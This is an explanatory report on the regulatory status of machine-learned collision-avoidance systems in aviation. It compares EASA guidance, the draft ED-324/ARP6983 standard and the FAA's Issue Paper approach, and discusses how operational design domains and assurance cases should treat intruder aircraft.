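EASA classifies AI systems by how much people are involved. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems act under a person's oversight, and Level 3 systems may act with little or no human intervention. A learned system that only advises a pilot would probably be Level 1. An uncrewed aircraft that avoids traffic by itself when its remote pilot doesn't respond would be at or near Level 3.

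EASA published its current guidance, Issue 02 of its Concept Paper, in 2024. It covers machine learning at Levels 1 and 2 and is, in its own words, not "definitive or detailed guidance". According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only systems trained offline by supervised learning, meaning from examples with known answers, and only where the learned part does not need assurance level A or B, the two strictest.

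A failure that could steer one aircraft into another would probably count as hazardous or catastrophic, and so require level B or A. A collision avoidance policy trained by reinforcement learning fails both conditions. A network that copies the ACAS Xu table fails only the second, because its developers can train it offline on the table's outputs.

The same guidance could also reduce the benefit of a run-time guard. A designer would want to give the guarded policy a low assurance level because the fallback provides the safety. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA doesn't allow a lower level merely because the learned part belongs to a larger system. The designer would have to show that the guard contains the policy's failures, which again depends on the limits set for intruders.

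In November 2025, EASA issued NPA 2025-07, a draft of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA presents them as its response to the section of the EU's AI Act on high-risk systems. The trade outlet Unmanned Airspace reports that the draft covers supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2, and that EASA intends to add reinforcement learning later. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, to apply the general framework to each branch of aviation.

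The other proposal, Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper (EASA, 2026), goes further by adding reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems. EASA released it in June 2026, took comments until 12 August, and describes it as exploratory, with more work to follow. It gives developers of learned avoidance policies an early view of EASA's thinking, but it is not a rule under which they can obtain approval.

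According to a blog post that summarises its opening chapters, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learning system and aims instead to limit and manage the uncertainty. For Level 3 it introduces "delegated oversight", in which an independent system does the job of a watchful human. That system resembles the monitor in run-time assurance and would raise the same question about what the monitor assumes.

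The post also describes a "net safety benefit". If an applicant shows that a system makes flying safer overall, EASA could lower the system's required assurance level by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures. An avoidance controller graded hazardous, for example, might need level C instead of B. This is reasonable for equipment meant to prevent collisions. But the applicant would have to measure the benefit, probably on an encounter model, so a mistake about intruders could exaggerate the benefit and reduce the scrutiny the controller receives.

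### The draft industry standard

Committees at SAE International and EUROCAE have been developing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, ED-324/ARP6983, since 2019. It would supplement ARP4754 and DO-178C with steps they lack, such as control of the training data.

Like EASA's first guidance, the draft excludes learned avoidance policies in two ways. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE said that the first issue would cover only supervised learning that stops before the system enters service, and only up to level C. They left reinforcement learning to a second issue. The first SAE ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, and the two organizations hoped to publish in June 2026.

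They missed that date. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026. The working group plans a separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, due on 30 June 2027.

The page also says that AI has "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", unlike other avionics software. Bezzecchi and colleagues, by contrast, say a trained model's outputs are neither random nor unpredictable. SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation supports their view by treating a deployed model as ordinary software that is either correct or incorrect. The draft also supports this view because it covers only models that have stopped learning. Engineers can also freeze a reinforcement learning policy and make it deterministic, so randomness is a poor reason to treat it differently. The harder problem is that its training data come from a simulator.

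### The American approach

The FAA has chosen to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. An applicant with a new kind of system negotiates an Issue Paper, which records how the applicant will show that the system meets the existing rules. The FAA's 2024 roadmap distinguishes "learned" systems, which no longer change, from "learning" systems, which still change, and limits the first approvals to learned systems. It also favours starting with less critical functions.

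Bezzecchi and colleagues describe in detail one case from Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works. Collins built a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude, in place of an algorithm that needed much more computing. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its ODD, the origin of the training data, the training procedure, and test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on what evidence would satisfy the rules, and the FAA approved the Issue Paper.

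This is a precedent for neural networks in the cockpit, but it addresses little of the intruder problem. The function is at level D, close to the least strict, and the pilot can ignore a poor recommendation. A conventional algorithm for the same task already existed, just as the ACAS Xu table existed before the networks that compress it. The network recommends an altitude for efficiency, so it doesn't have to predict what a nearby pilot will do.

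The FAA also wants to gain early experience in lower-risk settings such as drones and cargo flights. This works better for most systems than for collision avoidance. A wrong cruise recommendation on a cargo drone wastes fuel, but an error by its avoidance controller may cause it to hit an airliner, so the risk also depends on who else is in the airspace, not just who is aboard the drone.

Britain's military regulator similarly recommends that early uses of machine learning rely on suitable methods, such as supervised learning, and on models that stay fixed within a defined operational design domain (MAA, 2025).

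The table gives the position in October 2026:

| Document or process | Status | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Guidance, not binding | Not covered |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposal; comments closed in March 2026 | To be added later |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Proposal; comments closed in August 2026 | Covered |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft, due in December 2026 | Left to a second issue |
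| FAA Issue Papers | In use, one project at a time | Open to negotiation |

### An ODD that depends on other pilots

Almost all of these approaches rely on an operational design domain (ODD). According to mefby's summary, EASA treats the ODD as a substitute for tracing a network's behaviour back to requirements. Even if nobody can explain a particular output, engineers can show that it occurred in conditions for which they had evidence.

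An operator can usually stay within an operational design domain (ODD) by choosing when and where to fly. If the ODD excludes icing, the operator can check the forecast and wait. But the operator can't prevent an intruder from suddenly diving, and that dive may put the ownship outside its ODD during the encounter, when it needs the controller.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from DLR, notes that EASA requires developers to define an operational design domain (ODD) but gives no further guidance on how. It offers a framework, with collision avoidance as the example. An ODD can describe intruders in at least three ways.

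One option is to restrict the airspace, so that an operator could fly only where every aircraft must carry a transponder and follow air traffic control. This would keep out most gliders without transponders. But such a rule controls equipment and permission to enter, not how aircraft behave once inside. The collisions over Brazil, Überlingen and Washington all involved aircraft under air traffic control.

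Another approach is to assume limits on the intruder's behavior, such as a maximum vertical speed of 1,200 ft per minute. Engineers can then prove a definite result for intruders within those limits. But the ownship can't tell in advance whether an intruder will stay within them, and a tracker needs a few seconds to detect that it hasn't. The limits also give manufacturers an incentive to narrow the operational design domain, since this makes their evidence look better and they could say after a collision that the intruder was outside the domain. The simplified DLR tables, in which both aircraft always fly at 118 knots, show how a system can be fully correct within a domain that leaves out most real traffic.

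A better option is to include every physically possible intruder but require different performance against different groups. Suppose a regulator sets the following maximum risk ratios. The last two columns give two guesses about each group's share of the NMACs that would happen without the system:

| Intruder | Maximum risk ratio | Share, first guess | Share, second guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has compatible equipment and obeys it | 2% | 90% | 80% |
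| Ignores advisories or has no equipment | 15% | 9% | 10% |
| Manoeuvres abruptly or with hostile intent | 60% | 1% | 10% |
| Overall | | 3.75% | 9.1% |

The overall figure more than doubles between the two guesses, but the three limits don't change. Engineers can test the controller against each group without knowing how common the groups are. The groups' shares are a separate claim about traffic, which the regulator can check in service. If operators record many more abrupt intruders than expected, the regulator can correct that group's share without rejecting the other evidence.

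Someone still has to judge how the abrupt intruders should fly in the tests, and a limit of 60% against hostile ones would be hard to verify because they adapt. A regulator may also struggle to tell the public that it has approved a system that fails more than half the time against one group. But leaving these intruders out of the ODD would hide that weakness without removing it.

EASA suggests that authorities ask whether the evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions" and how an operator will detect changes in the data after deployment. For an avoidance controller, those questions should apply to the intruders as well as the ownship's sensors and software.

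### Assurance arguments for reinforcement learning

An assurance case is a written argument that divides a safety claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, helps developers build one for a component trained by supervised learning. Such a component has a fixed set of training data, so a reviewer can ask whether the data represent real conditions. The reviewer can also check that the test data are separate from the training data, as AMLAS requires.

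Reinforcement learning has no fixed data set. The encounters in training depend on how the simulated intruders fly and on what the policy itself does, so they change as the policy improves. Researchers have therefore adapted AMLAS to reinforcement learning by having developers build the assurance argument iteratively. They demonstrate the process on a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a goal without colliding. This is a useful first test, but a wheeled vehicle can usually stop and wait, whereas an aeroplane has to keep flying while the intruder's next manoeuvre is still unknown.

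Another group has proposed certification guidelines for reinforcement learning in air transport operations, because EASA's early guidance covered only supervised learning. These guidelines are closer to the right setting. The two proposals also differ in form, which affects whether a developer has to defend the simulated traffic. A developer following guidelines has to do so only if one of the steps requires it. In an assurance case, the developer has to state that the simulated intruders represent real ones, and a reviewer can then challenge that claim.

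The developer of a learned avoidance policy would need to show where the list of intruder types came from and that each type responds realistically to the policy's manoeuvres. Recorded traffic could support the first for common intruders. The second is harder to show, because there are no recordings of how pilots respond to the policy until it flies among real aircraft. A regulator could allow limited flights to collect these recordings, with a proven system such as ACAS X ready to take over, but it would have to permit those flights before the evidence was complete.
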